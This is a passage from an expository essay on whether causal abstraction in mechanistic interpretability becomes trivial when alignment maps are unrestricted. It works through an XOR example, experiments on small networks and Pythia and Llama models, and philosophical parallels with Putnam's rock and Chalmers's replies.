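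The network has two hidden layers. The three units in the first layer compute x1 − x2, x2 − x1 and 1 + 2x1 + x2, with negative values set to zero. The second layer has two units, h1 and h2. Unit h1 adds the first two units, which gives the right answer, and h2 copies the third, which numbers the inputs from 1 to 4. The network outputs 1 if h1 is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise, so h2 has no effect on the output. This network satisfies all five assumptions.

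There are at least two ways to compute XOR with one intermediate variable. Algorithm 1 stores the first bit and then compares it with the second. Algorithm 2 works out the finished answer, stores it, and then simply outputs it. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, have a compact notation for algorithms like these. The variable is v = f(x), and the output is y = g(x, v). After a swap from source s into base b, the algorithm's output is

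y = g(b, f(s))

For algorithm 1, this is the XOR of the source's first bit and the base's second bit. For algorithm 2, it is the XOR of the source's two bits.

We match the variable to the first coordinate of the second hidden layer and leave the second coordinate spare. The four natural states then get these coordinates:

| Input | Activations (h1, h2) | New coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
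| (0, 1) | (1, 2) | (2, 2) |
| (1, 0) | (1, 3) | (3, 3) |
| (1, 1) | (0, 4) | (4, 4) |

With four sources and four bases, there are sixteen possible swaps of the first coordinate. In four of them, the source and base are the same input, so nothing changes. The other twelve produce recombined states. The next table lists the output each algorithm requires for each swap, with algorithm 1 before the slash and algorithm 2 after it. Cells where the source and base are the same have a single entry because both algorithms give the ordinary answer.

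| | Source (0, 0) | Source (0, 1) | Source (1, 0) | Source (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (0, 0) | 0 | 0 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 0 |
| Base (0, 1) | 1 / 0 | 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| Base (1, 0) | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 1 | 1 / 0 |
| Base (1, 1) | 1 / 0 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 |

The algorithms give different outputs for eight of the twelve recombined states. For example, when the source is (1, 0) and the base is (0, 1), Algorithm 1 compares the source's first bit, 1, with the base's second bit, 1, and gives 0. Algorithm 2 stores the source's answer, so it gives 1.

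It remains to choose activations for the recombined states. A simple rule is to send the coordinates (i, j) to the activations

h1 = the output the algorithm demands, h2 = 10i + j

The value of h2 is different for each of the twelve combinations and is always at least 12. On its own, the network never produces an h2 above 4, so it never uses these activations. In the example, the base has the coordinates (2, 2) and the source (3, 3), so the swap gives (3, 2). If we are matching algorithm 1, the inverse map turns (3, 2) into the activations (0, 32), and the network outputs 0. If we are matching algorithm 2, it turns (3, 2) into (1, 32), and the network outputs 1. In this and every other case, the network's output matches that of the algorithm we are matching, so both algorithms have an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%.

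The last step gives new coordinates to the activations whose original coordinates have been taken. For example, the input (1, 1) has the activations (0, 4), which the map now sends to (4, 4). The network never produces the activations (4, 4), but they would otherwise have kept the same coordinates, so the map sends them to (0, 4). The finished map moves thirty points in the plane and leaves all the others where they were.

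Algorithm 2 did not need any of this. By the second hidden layer, the network has already computed the answer and stored it in h1, so swapping h1 alone transfers the source's answer to the base. Algorithm 1 is a much worse description of this layer, because it still has to make the comparison, while the network only has to read the answer from h1.

No linear map can match algorithm 1 here. Under a linear map, a swap changes h1 by q(source) − q(base), where q is a fixed quantity computed from the activations. With (0, 0) as the base, h1 starts at 0, and the source (1, 0) has to raise it above 0.5, so q(1, 0) must exceed q(0, 0) by more than 0.5. With (0, 1) as the base, h1 starts at 1, and the same source has to lower it to 0.5 or less, so q(0, 1) must exceed q(1, 0) by at least 0.5. Together, these mean that q(0, 1) exceeds q(0, 0) by more than 1. Swapping the source (0, 0) into the base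 (0, 1) therefore lowers h1 from 1 to below 0, and the output becomes 0. Under algorithm 1 the output should be 1, because both inputs have the same first bit. An unrestricted map avoids this problem because it can send each combination of activations anywhere.

### Where the answers come from

The network, its weights and its four natural states are the same for both algorithms. All the differences between the two sets of results come from the map, whose builder copied them from the algorithms. This is clear in the miniature, where h1 in each new state is the algorithm's answer. The network contributes the last step, from h1 to the output, and any network that can output both 0 and 1 could contribute as much.

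The network has many causal abstractions besides these two algorithms. There are twelve recombined states and two possible outputs, so the table can be filled in 2¹², or 4,096, ways. Each way belongs to some algorithm for XOR, which could store the number of the input and then use both that number and the actual input to look up its output in the table. When nobody intervenes, the stored number matches the actual input and the algorithm gives the right answer. All 4,096 algorithms are causal abstractions of the network, so learning that one of them is does not rule out any of the others.

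In the theorem's construction, a swap cannot fail, because whoever builds the map checks the network's output for each new state before assigning it. The swap in the hand-built network for hierarchical equality could have failed if the later layers had had other weights, because nobody had chosen the resulting activations to get the right verdict.

Sutter and colleagues write that their construction requires perfect information about the hidden states and the network, and they call it "a form of extreme overfitting". A model overfits when it memorises its training examples, including their accidental details, instead of learning a pattern. The construction only memorises, and the amount it has to memorise grows quickly. With a thousand prompts and one variable, there are a million combinations of source and base, and the map has to store the right destination for 999,000 of them.

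The theorem is still a real result about causal abstraction, because it shows that, given the five assumptions, the definition excludes no algorithm for a task unless it also restricts the map. The definition might have seemed strict enough to exclude most of them, since it requires the right output after every permitted swap. Geiger and colleagues likewise connect what a network computes to which operations on it should count.

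### Learning the map and applying it to new inputs

The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from a limited number of examples, as Sutter and colleagues say explicitly. Gradient descent adjusts a map gradually, and a reversible neural network of limited size can only represent certain maps, so training is unlikely to find one that sends each point in a list of isolated points to an arbitrary destination. In their experiments, one algorithm for hierarchical equality stayed near chance even with non-linear maps.

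The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a map made for some inputs will work for others. In the miniature, suppose the network receives the slightly noisy input (1, 0.01). Then h1 is 0.99, and the output is 1, as it would be for (1, 0). But the activations are now (0.99, 3.01), and the map leaves them unchanged because they are not among its thirty special points. If we use this input as the source and (0, 1) as the base, the swap gives the coordinates (0.99, 2). The inverse map leaves these unchanged too, and the output is 1. Under Algorithm 1 it should still be 0, so changing one input by 0.01 has broken the match.

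We could add (1, 0.01) to the list of inputs and construct a new map that handles it correctly. The theorem guarantees a suitable map for any countable list, but the map may have to change whenever the list does. The forum post *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* makes a related point with a much simpler map. It describes a model with two inputs that are always equal, only one of which affects the output. An abstraction that treats the other input as the cause passes the formal test, but it makes wrong predictions as soon as the two inputs differ. The post objects that the abstraction was wrong about the mechanism even before the inputs differed. One reader replied that such an explanation should state the condition under which it holds, here, that the inputs are equal.

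Accepting only maps that are simple and that also work on inputs not used to construct them excludes the theorem's map, but not every spurious match. *Parasite Features* proves a second existence theorem, for linear maps. It requires two directions in a layer's activations: one that splits the network's states into two well-separated groups according to some feature of the input, and one along which movement changes the output predictably. If the groups are compact enough and far enough apart, a linear map can join the two directions, even if the network itself does not, so that a difference in the feature pushes the output across the line.

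For instance, a language model may represent whether the subject of a sentence is a man or a woman, and may separately have a direction that makes "are" more likely than "is". A map that joins the two can make it look as if the model uses a plural verb whenever the subject is a woman. Sutter, Yao and colleagues found such a map for the language model Pythia-1B, and it had a strong effect on sentences it was not trained on. Testing on new sentences does not reveal that the map created the link, because the model separates them by gender just as it did the training sentences.

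They also found a case that could mislead a researcher. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens, and a benchmark for interpretability methods includes the hypothesis that language models do this too. Rotations fail to find the carried one in Llama-3.1-8B. A slightly more flexible linear map finds something that behaves like it, since swapping its value changes the answer by ten. But the map had joined two different directions, one that separates sums with a carry from sums without one, and another that shifts the answer. When the researchers removed both directions from the layer, the model still got 98.8% of the sums right, compared with 99.1% before. They note that other parts of a model can sometimes make up for a missing one, so the small drop is strong evidence, though not proof, that the model was not using these directions to add.

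## What it means that the interventions cannot be found

In 1876 Lucas proved that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is not prime, and in 1903 Frank Nelson Cole found its factors, 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287. In the years between, people had three different reasons to say that nobody could find the factors. Lucas's proof did not supply them, trying one divisor after another would have found them but took too long by hand, and everyone who had tried had failed. None of these was a reason to think that the number was prime.

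Someone who says that nobody can find the interventions that match a network to an algorithm may mean any of these things. They may also mean that researchers can find interventions that work on the inputs used to find them but fail on other inputs. This last meaning has no counterpart in Lucas's problem.

| What people may mean | What follows if they are right |
|---|---|
| The proof gives no procedure for producing a map | The proof is a reason to believe that a map exists, but no help in getting one |
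| A procedure exists but costs too much | Nobody has the map now, though a cheaper method could change that |
| A map fits the inputs used to learn it but fails on new ones | The map describes those inputs and not the network's general behaviour |
| The searches so far have failed | These methods, with this much effort, do not find a map |

### A proof that is almost a procedure

This theorem is only partly open to the complaint that an existence proof gives no procedure. In their article on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues suggest reading the proof as a "recipe" for building the map, one that is always feasible in principle but may not be in practice. They are right for a finite list of inputs, because the builder only has to find one set of activations for each possible output.

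For an infinite list, the recipe can fail at the last step, which finds new coordinates for activations whose old coordinates are taken. Sutter and colleagues give a short program for this step. It follows a chain of points until it reaches a free one, which always happens when the list is finite. But suppose that the network's nth state is (n, n) and the builder gives it the coordinates (n − 1, n − 1). The activations (0, 0) now need new coordinates, and the program tries (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and so on forever, because all of these are taken. The theorem still holds, since enough free points remain for some pairing to exist, but that does not guarantee that the program will find one. The builder can avoid this problem by choosing coordinates that do not overlap with the activations in use.

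The amount of computation required is a more serious obstacle. With n inputs and k variables in a layer, swaps can produce n^(k+1) combinations of coordinates. Sixteen inputs and two variables give 4,096 combinations. With a vocabulary of 260,000 tokens and just one variable, even very short prompts of two tokens give nearly 5 × 10²¹.

Looking for simpler maps can also take a lot of computation because, as *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* notes, researchers often have to test many candidates. There are about 43 million ways to assign each of sixteen neurons to B1, to B2 or to neither, and more than 10³⁶⁶ for a 768-neuron layer of the language model BERT. Geiger and colleagues therefore tried only groups of neighbouring neurons when they searched neuron by neuron, and they warned that without an exhaustive search "we risk missing the best alignment entirely".

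Distributed alignment search often finds a good rotation with little computation, which shows how quickly a judgement about the computation a search needs can go out of date. The later experiments by Sutter and colleagues, which used much more flexible maps, took three weeks on ten desktop computers for the small networks and about thirty hours on a single graphics processor for the language models. A failed search of that size is weak evidence about what a larger one would find.

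### Two algorithms found and one missed

Sutter and colleagues trained a three-layer network, sixteen units wide, to solve hierarchical equality with more than 99% accuracy. Each object was a list of four random numbers. They looked for three algorithms in the network: one that compares both pairs separately, one that compares only the left pair as a separate step, and one that copies the first object and does all the comparisons at the end. For each algorithm, they learned maps from 1.28 million swaps, tested them on 10,000 new ones, and reported the best of ten runs. Their non-linear map was a reversible neural network with ten layers.

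The accuracy for the two comparing algorithms fell sharply in the third layer with rotations, but was nearly perfect in every layer with the non-linear map. The accuracy for the copying algorithm stayed at around 50% with both kinds of map.

That is exactly the chance level, so the search had found nothing of use. After a swap, the copying algorithm compares the source's first object with the base's second object, then checks whether the result agrees with the result for the base's right pair. The right pair matches in half of the inputs, so the final answer is "same" half the time, whatever the first comparison gives. Always answering "same" would therefore score 50%. A swap that changed nothing would also score 50%, because two random objects almost never coincide and the algorithm nearly always treats the left pair as mismatched after a swap. The undisturbed network agrees with it whenever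 the base's left pair really is mismatched, which is half the time.

The theorem does not cover the whole task when the inputs are real numbers. But any experiment uses a finite list of inputs, and the theorem covers that list if its other assumptions hold. The researchers had found no two inputs with the same activations, so they had reason to expect a perfect map existed for their data.

In an appendix they looked for the cause of the failure. The map's accuracy never rose above 55% even on the training swaps, so it had not simply memorised those and failed to generalise to new ones. When they cut the number of training swaps to 1,000, its accuracy on them passed 99%. They concluded that the reversible network probably lacked the capacity for such a complicated map. This fits the tiny distances they had measured between inputs that differ only in details such as which object comes first,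 because the copying algorithm depends on those details.

Limited capacity may not be the only reason the search for the copying algorithm failed. Each search on this task stopped after five passes through the training data, or 1,000 steps, without an improvement of at least 0.001. In one of the language-model experiments, a search made no progress between about step 4,000 and step 6,000, then suddenly found a good map. A limit of 1,000 steps without progress would have ended that search too early. The two set-ups differ in other ways, so their steps are not directly comparable. But the result with 1,000 swaps does not rule out that the search for the copying algorithm needed more time as well as, or instead of, a larger map.

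Geiger and colleagues write that Sutter and colleagues found it "strikingly difficult" to identify the interventions, and that even multi-layered reversible networks could not learn them. This is true of the copying algorithm but not of the two comparing algorithms, for which a multi-layered reversible network learned suitable interventions in every layer, including the one where rotations had failed. The difficulty of finding the interventions that the theorem guarantees therefore depends on the algorithm, the network and the search, and the experiments do not show that they are hard to find in general.

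### Matches in networks that cannot do the task

The search can also succeed on a network that cannot do the task. Sutter and colleagues applied it to small networks with random weights, which had learned nothing about hierarchical equality. With the most complex map, the algorithm that compares both pairs still reached an accuracy of more than 80%. This is possible because random later layers also give each answer for some activations, and a flexible map can send the swapped states to those activations.

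These untrained networks fall outside the theorem, which assumes that the network and the algorithm agree without interventions. If the base and the source are the same input, a swap changes nothing, so an untrained network still gives its own wrong answers under any map. Randomly drawn inputs almost never produce such a swap, so accuracy on the test could reach 100% for a network that the algorithm does not abstract at all. A good score in an untrained network therefore reflects the search and the test, and is not an instance of what the theorem proves.

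Another experiment used networks whose internal workings the researchers had chosen. The task involves three pairs of objects, and the answer is "true" if the second pair matches and at least one of the others does too. The algorithm "and-or-and" checks whether the first two pairs both match and whether the last two both match, and answers "true" if either check succeeds. The algorithm "and-or" checks whether the second pair matches and whether at least one of the others does, and answers "true" if both checks succeed. The researchers trained some networks to store the variables of "and-or-and" in particular neurons of the second layer, and others to store those of "and-or". They did this by performing swaps and adjusting each network's weights until its outputs agreed with the algorithm's. Then they froze the weights and looked for both algorithms in that layer.

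| Algorithm in the network | Algorithm searched for | Single neurons or rotations | Non-linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| And-or-and | And-or-and | about 100% | about 100% |
| And-or-and | And-or | about 75% | almost the same as for and-or-and |
| And-or | And-or | about 100% | about 100% |
| And-or | And-or-and | about 65% | about 100% |

The simple maps identified the algorithm that the researchers had put in the network, while the powerful map hardly distinguished it from its rival. In this case, failing to find the interventions with a simple map was more informative than finding them with the powerful one.

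### New names

The same thing happened in language models. Sutter and colleagues used four models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters (adjustable weights). The task was to finish sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person introduced, and it outputs the other person's name. The test compares only the two names in the sentence, so guessing would score 50%.

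Only the two larger models had learned the task, yet the search found a perfect match in untrained models of all four sizes. It did less well in the two smaller models after training, even though they had learned something about language. The researchers suggest that long training had made these small models' activations so similar to one another that the map could no longer extract the information it needed.

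In these experiments, the training and test data had no sentences in common, but they used the same names. The researchers repeated the search on the largest model with no names in common either. In the untrained model, they could no longer find a map that worked on the test sentences. In the trained model, the non-linear map still matched perfectly and the rotation still did fairly well. The main text of their paper mentions only that the map fails on new names, so readers could think it failed in the trained model too.

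The difference probably comes from how each model links a name in the prompt to the same name as an output. A trained model that can do the task has a general way of repeating names from the prompt. An untrained model has no useful link between the two, so the map has to learn one separately for each name, which it cannot do for names it wasn't trained on.

The failure on new names is good evidence that the original map for the untrained model depended on a particular list of names. Another map might still handle the new names, and anyone could look for one by adding them to the training data and searching again. Success on new inputs is also limited evidence, because Sutter and colleagues later found spurious matches that carry over to new sentences even with linear maps. The discussion in *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* shows that no finite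 test can guarantee the next result. If an abstraction of a model is valid for inputs 1 to n, there is always another model that behaves identically on those inputs but for which the abstraction fails at input n + 1. Someone who has tested only the first n inputs cannot tell which model they have.

Geiger and colleagues raise the same worry about methods that learn where a variable is located. The variable may exist only on the narrow range of inputs used to find it, and this risk grows as the methods become more powerful and better able to overfit. Researchers who report a map should therefore also report how the test inputs differed from those used to find the map, since tests on new sentences and on new names gave opposite results for the same untrained model.

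### What a failed search is evidence for

Normally, a failed search is some evidence that the thing is not there. How strong the evidence is depends on how likely the search was to succeed. Let p be the probability, before the search, that a suitable map exists, and let d be the probability that the search would find it if it did. After a failure, the probability that a map exists is

p(1 − d) / ( p(1 − d) + 1 − p )

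Suppose p, the probability that a map exists, is 50% before the search. If d, the chance that the search would find an existing map, is 90%, a failed search lowers p to about 9%. If d is 20%, p falls only to about 44%. But if a proof has already established that a map exists, p stays at 100% whatever d is, and the failure is evidence only about the search.

In their language-model experiments, Sutter and colleagues looked at five versions of the 410-million-parameter model, trained from different random starting weights. One never learned the name task. Another learned it, but unexpectedly, even complex maps did not match that version to the algorithm. They blamed the training of the map, for which they had lacked the computing power to try many settings. This could look like an excuse without the theorem, which makes a fault in the search the natural explanation, provided that its assumptions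 hold for the model.

They were less consistent about the task with three pairs. A one-layer reversible map never reached a perfect score for the and-or algorithm in the network's second layer, however wide they made it. Partly because of such failures, they hypothesized that and-or "may not be a true abstraction of the model's behaviour". But their ten-layer map matched both algorithms almost perfectly in every layer of the network. If "abstraction" allows any invertible map, the smaller map's failures were no evidence for the hypothesis. They might instead be evidence that no simple map makes and-or an abstraction of the network.

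The theorem does not guarantee that a simple map exists, so a failed search can still be evidence against one. A search among rotations that gets no higher than 50% is evidence that no rotation works, and a failed search among single neurons is evidence that no single-neuron map works. Neither result is much evidence about larger classes of maps. Geiger and colleagues trained BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another, for example whether talking to someone in a taxi implies talking to someone in a car. They looked for an algorithm with two variables, one for whether the sentences contain a "not" and one for how the two differing words are related. In the ninth of twelve layers, the best rotation matched the algorithm perfectly, but the nearest map restricted to single neurons reached only 51%, so a search limited to single neurons would have missed the match.

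Even within a class, a failed search is weaker evidence than a proof of impossibility. For the small XOR network, a short proof showed that no linear map matches the algorithm that stores the first bit. For most trained networks no such proof exists, so researchers have to estimate how likely their search was to find a map if one existed. They can do this by running the search on networks in which they have planted the algorithm, as in the experiment with three pairs.

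### Building the interventions as a table

The interventions guaranteed by the theorem are easy to find if the list of inputs is short. Hierarchical equality has sixteen inputs when each object is either 0 or 1. If B1 and B2 are in the same layer, there are 4,096 combinations of coordinates, of which sixteen are the network's own states. Finding the interventions means choosing activations for the other 4,080, which a computer can do almost instantly. The same method works for a hundred prompts to a language model, which produce 9,900 swaps for one variable.

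If the network gives two inputs the same activations, as the hand-built network does, a suitable table may not exist. If the list is long, the table becomes too large to build. Apart from these two cases, people who call the interventions unrecoverable usually mean that they cannot recover them in a form that holds beyond the table.

Even that is not quite right, because a rule can replace the table. Suppose someone has one set of activations for each possible output of a language model. To carry out a swap, they use the coordinates to identify the base prompt and the source prompt, which is possible in principle if no two prompts share the same activations. They then run the algorithm on these prompts to get the required output, take the stored activations for that output, and shift them by a tiny amount unique to this pair of prompts, so that no two swaps produce the same activations. If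 activations had unlimited precision, this rule would work for every prompt, including prompts with names nobody had used before.

The rule passes the test that the map for the untrained Pythia model failed, but only because the rule contains the algorithm. Researchers therefore lack a map that holds for new inputs without itself running the algorithm. High accuracy does not show that they have found one, since a map that runs the whole algorithm would be just as accurate.

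## Whether the proof shows that the network runs the algorithm

A table, a rule or a theorem can establish that some map matches a network to an algorithm. Whether the network therefore runs the algorithm is a further question, and answering it takes a premise about what running an algorithm amounts to. The whole argument has three lines:

1. A system runs an algorithm if the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the system under some alignment map.
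2. For every algorithm that solves the network's task, such a map exists.
3. So the network runs every algorithm that solves its task.

The theorem proves the second line under its five assumptions, and the third line follows from the first two. Any dispute is therefore about the first line, a definition that accepts any invertible map. Because of the conclusion, Sutter and colleagues call causal abstraction vacuous unless researchers restrict the map. Geiger and colleagues accept both the definition and the conclusion. Like philosophers, they call the relation between a system and the algorithms it runs "implementation".

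People who accept the definition can say what the network actually does. The small network for XOR, for example, actually stores the first bit and then compares it with the second. It also actually stores the finished answer and reads it out, and it actually runs the other 4,094 algorithms that fit it. Anyone who rejects the definition can say only that the network possibly runs any one of these.

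### Rocks, walls and input memories

The argument has a precedent in the philosophy of mind. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object runs every finite-state automaton, a machine with a finite set of states and a rule for which state follows which. He used this claim against the theory that having a mind is running the right program, because if the claim is true, a rock runs that program too.

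In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) goes through the proof using an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B, and a rock between 12:00 and 12:07. Radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep disturbing the rock, so it is never in exactly the same total state twice. Chalmers divides the seven minutes into seven stretches and writes s1 to s7 for the sets of states that the rock passes through in each. He then defines a as "in s1, s3, s5 or s7" and b as "in s2, s4 or s6". The rock goes through a, b, a, b, a, b, a, matching the automaton's A, B, A, B, A, B, A. Grouping the sets differently matches the same rock to a different automaton.

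John Searle made a similar claim in less detail. He thought the wall behind him could count as running the word processor WordStar, because so much goes on inside a wall that some pattern in it must have the program's structure.

Chalmers objected that Putnam's grouping describes only one stretch of the rock's history. It doesn't specify what the rock would have done if it had been very slightly warmer. To run an automaton, a system must be such that it would go from state a to state b however it got into a, and the same must hold for states it never enters. *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation* (Sprevak, 2012) gives the example of an adding machine, which must be disposed to give the right answer even to sums that nobody enters.

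This was for a time the standard reply to Putnam, but Chalmers himself showed that its requirement is easy to satisfy. Suppose an object contains a clock, a part that reliably steps through a series of states, and a dial, a part that stays wherever someone sets it. The clock makes the transitions reliable. The dial's unused settings provide other possible histories, which can stand for the states the automaton never visits. Any object with both parts, such as one with a wristwatch inside it, runs every automaton that takes no input.

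Automata that take inputs are harder to match, because the object must respond correctly to every input in every state. Chalmers showed that they can be matched too, if the object has an input memory, a part that ends up in a different state for every possible series of inputs. Each memory state corresponds to only one series, so we can label it with the state the automaton would have reached after that series. An object with an input memory and a dial therefore runs every automaton that has the same input-output behaviour as the object.

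In his example, one machine outputs 0 whatever number it receives. Another works out whether the number is prime, then outputs 0 either way. Once the first machine has an input memory and a dial, it also runs the second machine's program. Chalmers found this "quite counterintuitive" but saw no way to avoid it for automata of this kind. Sprevak adds that this result would turn cognitive science into a form of behaviourism, since psychologists who agree about a person's behaviour often disagree about the method that produces it.

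### Requiring separate parts

Chalmers attributed the problem to the automata, whose states have no internal structure. A real program has many variables, and how each one changes depends on some of the others. He therefore used combinatorial-state automata instead, in which a state is a list of components. A system that runs one must have a separate part for each component, and each part must enter the correct next state for every combination of present states.

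The simple input memory fails when its parts hold records from different histories. Suppose each of three parts keeps its own record of the inputs, and we combine the first part's record from one history with the other parts' records from another. The first part should usually do something different because its neighbours have changed, but its own record contains nothing about them. Interchange interventions on networks create the same kind of combination.

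The trick still works if every part records the state of all the parts, but then a system with three parts triples in size at each step. After 100 steps it is about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as large. Chalmers concluded that probably no physically possible system could pass the test this way, though it still bothered him that a logically possible one could.

The theorem about networks avoids nearly all of these objections. It covers swaps from every source into every base, so it includes the required counterfactuals, and it requires the network and the algorithm to agree on inputs and outputs. Because it assumes that no layer loses information about the input, every layer acts as an input memory. The construction then does what Chalmers thought too demanding by making every coordinate record the whole input and, in later layers, the whole state of the previous layer, including states that only a swap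 can produce.

A network can do this because the theorem treats activations as numbers with unlimited precision. Even with limited precision, the records stay manageable in a network with few layers. If each layer has three coordinates, the records in the third hidden layer need be only nine times as long as those in the first. An algorithm with variables in each of a hundred layers would again require enormously long records.

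The construction violates one of Chalmers's conditions, which is that each component must have its own physical region. In the XOR network, for example, swapping the first coordinate alone can change both neurons. The theorem therefore does not trivialise accounts that require separate regions, and Geiger and colleagues go too far when they suggest that it plausibly trivialises all earlier causal accounts of implementation. Chalmers explained that without this condition, an arbitrary function of the whole system could determine the value of each component. The components would then no longer be independent, and any system that runs the corresponding automaton without parts would also run the one with parts. Within a layer, an unrestricted alignment map is such a function.

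But people who study trained networks cannot simply reinstate the condition. Training spreads variables over shared neurons, so a strict rule about regions would exclude the rotations that distributed alignment search finds, as well as the theorem's maps. Chalmers suspected that the rule was too strict, since a computer with virtual memory may keep a variable in different places at different times. He left open how far one could relax it "without letting in inappropriate systems". Allowing rotations relaxes the rule somewhat, and allowing arbitrary invertible maps removes it within a layer. His reply therefore doesn't rule out the theorem's maps for interpretability researchers, who had already given up the part of it that would have done so.

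### The case for a permissive definition

Geiger and colleagues know that the definition lets in strange cases and still recommend it as a minimal notion of implementation. They start from an interventionist view, on which explaining something means finding what makes a difference to it, answering questions about what would have happened if things had been different, and making some control possible, at least in principle. An algorithm that abstracts a network under some map meets these conditions, because for every question about what would happen if one of the algorithm's variables had another value, some operation on the network produces the corresponding result.

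These operations also let someone set one of the algorithm's variables without disturbing the others, and set two variables in either order with the same result. Some looser definitions of abstraction do not guarantee this, so even the permissive definition imposes some constraint.

Geiger and colleagues compare the theorem to results that people usually welcome. In 1970, for example, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby argued that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Such results let us infer internal structure from successful behaviour, and they do not restrict the mapping that reveals the structure either.

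The comparison also shows a drawback of the definition. If good performance and a few general assumptions guarantee that a network runs an algorithm, then someone who already knows that both hold learns nothing more about the network's insides from being told that it runs the algorithm. This is the behaviourism that Sprevak warned of. Geiger and colleagues accept this consequence because they do not think that every true claim about implementation explains much. They argue that when people feel that a network does not "really" run some algorithm, the feeling is about what makes a good explanation, not about implementation.

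### A circuit with an idle part

Their own test case is a circuit with seven variables. It solves the hierarchical equality task for objects that are 0 or 1, as the three-gate algorithm does, but it is wired differently:

- D1 = XNOR(A1, A2), which is 1 if the left pair matches
- D2 = the verdict on all four objects, worked out in one step
- C = D2

The circuit works out whether the left pair matches, but nothing in it depends on the result, D1. It also has no variable for whether the right pair matches. Most people would say that it does not solve the task by checking whether each pair matches and then comparing the results.

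But an invertible map turns it into the three-gate algorithm. Let B1 be D1, and let B2 be XNOR(D1, D2). If we know the verdict and whether the left pair matches, we can work out whether the right pair matches, so B2 always has the right value. We still need to find the operations on the circuit that amount to setting B1 and B2.

Take the input (1, 0, 1, 1), where the left pair differs and the right pair matches, and suppose we want to set B1 to 1. Overwriting D1 is not enough:

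| | Nobody intervenes | Only D1 set to 1 | B1 set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B1, B2 under the map | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

Overwriting D1 alone leaves the verdict unchanged. Under the map, it changes B2 as well as B1. To set only B1 to 1, we must also replace the function that computes D2, so that D2 computes XNOR(A3, A4), which is 1 if the right pair matches, instead of judging all four objects. The verdict then changes to 1, as it does in the three-gate algorithm. To set B1 to 0, we would fix D1 at 0 and make D2 equal to 1 when the right pair differs. (Geiger and colleagues print the recipe for 1 as the recipe for 0.) If we have already set B2, D2 becomes a constant, so the order of the two operations makes no difference.

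The control is perfect, but much of it comes from the person who intervenes. The original circuit never compares the right pair separately, and the replacement function adds that comparison. The swaps in the theorem are similar, since whoever built the map chose the new activations by running the algorithm.

Holding a variable at 1 means replacing its function with a constant, so a defender can reply that every intervention replaces a function. But a constant contains no step of the algorithm, and XNOR(A3, A4) is the step that the circuit was missing. Geiger and colleagues concede that if someone had learned to solve the task with this circuit, we might not want to explain their success by the three-gate algorithm, but they still count the circuit as an implementation of it.

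### Natural parts

One could exclude the circuit by saying that B2 is not a natural part of it. Geiger and colleagues mention this option and cite Godfrey-Smith (2009). *Triviality arguments against functionalism* examines and extends arguments that a functional description of a mind either fits any complex system or merely describes behaviour. Requiring the parts to be natural would protect such descriptions from these arguments if somebody could say what makes a part natural.

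Chalmers declined to answer Putnam by ruling out unnatural physical states because he saw no objective distinction between natural and unnatural states that could support this answer. Putnam's grouping of different physical states cannot be the whole problem, since Sprevak observes that legitimate physical quantities also cover many different states. A rock can have the same electric charge in countless arrangements, and the states of a personal computer can correspond to signals in different places at different times.

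Some tests are more specific than naturalness. Chalmers suggested requiring one uniform mechanism behind every transition, rather than a list of separate cases, though he did not work the idea out. The theorem's map would fail this test because its builder chooses a destination for each swap separately. Another test is how much of the computation the mapping itself does. The forum post *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn* points out that, by Putnam's logic, the list 1, 2, 3 and so on "implements" any program if we pair each number with the corresponding step. That mapping is just a list of the computation's steps, so someone must already have carried them out.

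Another reason to prefer linear maps for neural networks does not depend on metaphysics. Each layer takes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs, so later layers can easily use information that lies along a straight direction. Geiger and colleagues call this a decent heuristic. The training history of the largest language model that Sutter and colleagues studied provides some evidence for it. The model began to learn to complete sentences with the right name at around step 3,000. An eight-layer non-linear map matched the model to the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage, while the linear map's accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's own performance. Sutter and colleagues say that this inclines them towards linear maps, but that they cannot formally justify the intuition.

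A rule that allows only linear maps would also exclude some algorithms that networks do run. Geiger and colleagues cite small networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols. These networks are recurrent, which means they process a sequence one item at a time. They store a symbol's identity in the direction of an activation pattern and its position in the pattern's size, and no rotation separates the positions. Geiger and colleagues know of no variable stored in a non-linear way in a large pretrained language model, but one may still be found.

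*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (Ma and Kanai, 2026), which defends objective implementation in the debate about consciousness, distinguishes labels from causal organisation. An observer may call a voltage "1" or "0", but the label does not affect whether the voltage opens a gate in a circuit. Ma and Kanai require the relevant property to hold under any re-description that preserves the system's structure, as a triangle keeps its angles when someone rotates the axes.

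The distinction answers Searle, who could match his wall to WordStar only by relabelling what was happening in it anyway. It is less effective against the theorem, because the swaps physically change the activations and the output then changes as the algorithm predicts, so the match is more than a matter of labels. To apply the test, we also first have to say which structure a re-description must preserve. Rotating the axes preserves the triangle's angles, but an arbitrary invertible function on the plane can scatter its points anywhere. Choosing which structure to preserve brings back the original question of which maps to allow. Ma and Kanai want to settle such questions using the system's own dynamics, for example by measuring how informative its transitions are at each level of detail.

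Trained networks may also have no natural parts at the level where researchers look for algorithms. Stein argues in *Does Mechanistic Interpretability Research Provide Mechanistic Explanations?* that these networks resist decomposition into parts with functions of their own. If so, strictly requiring natural parts would exclude the theorem's matches along with many that researchers regard as discoveries.

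### Parts that represent something

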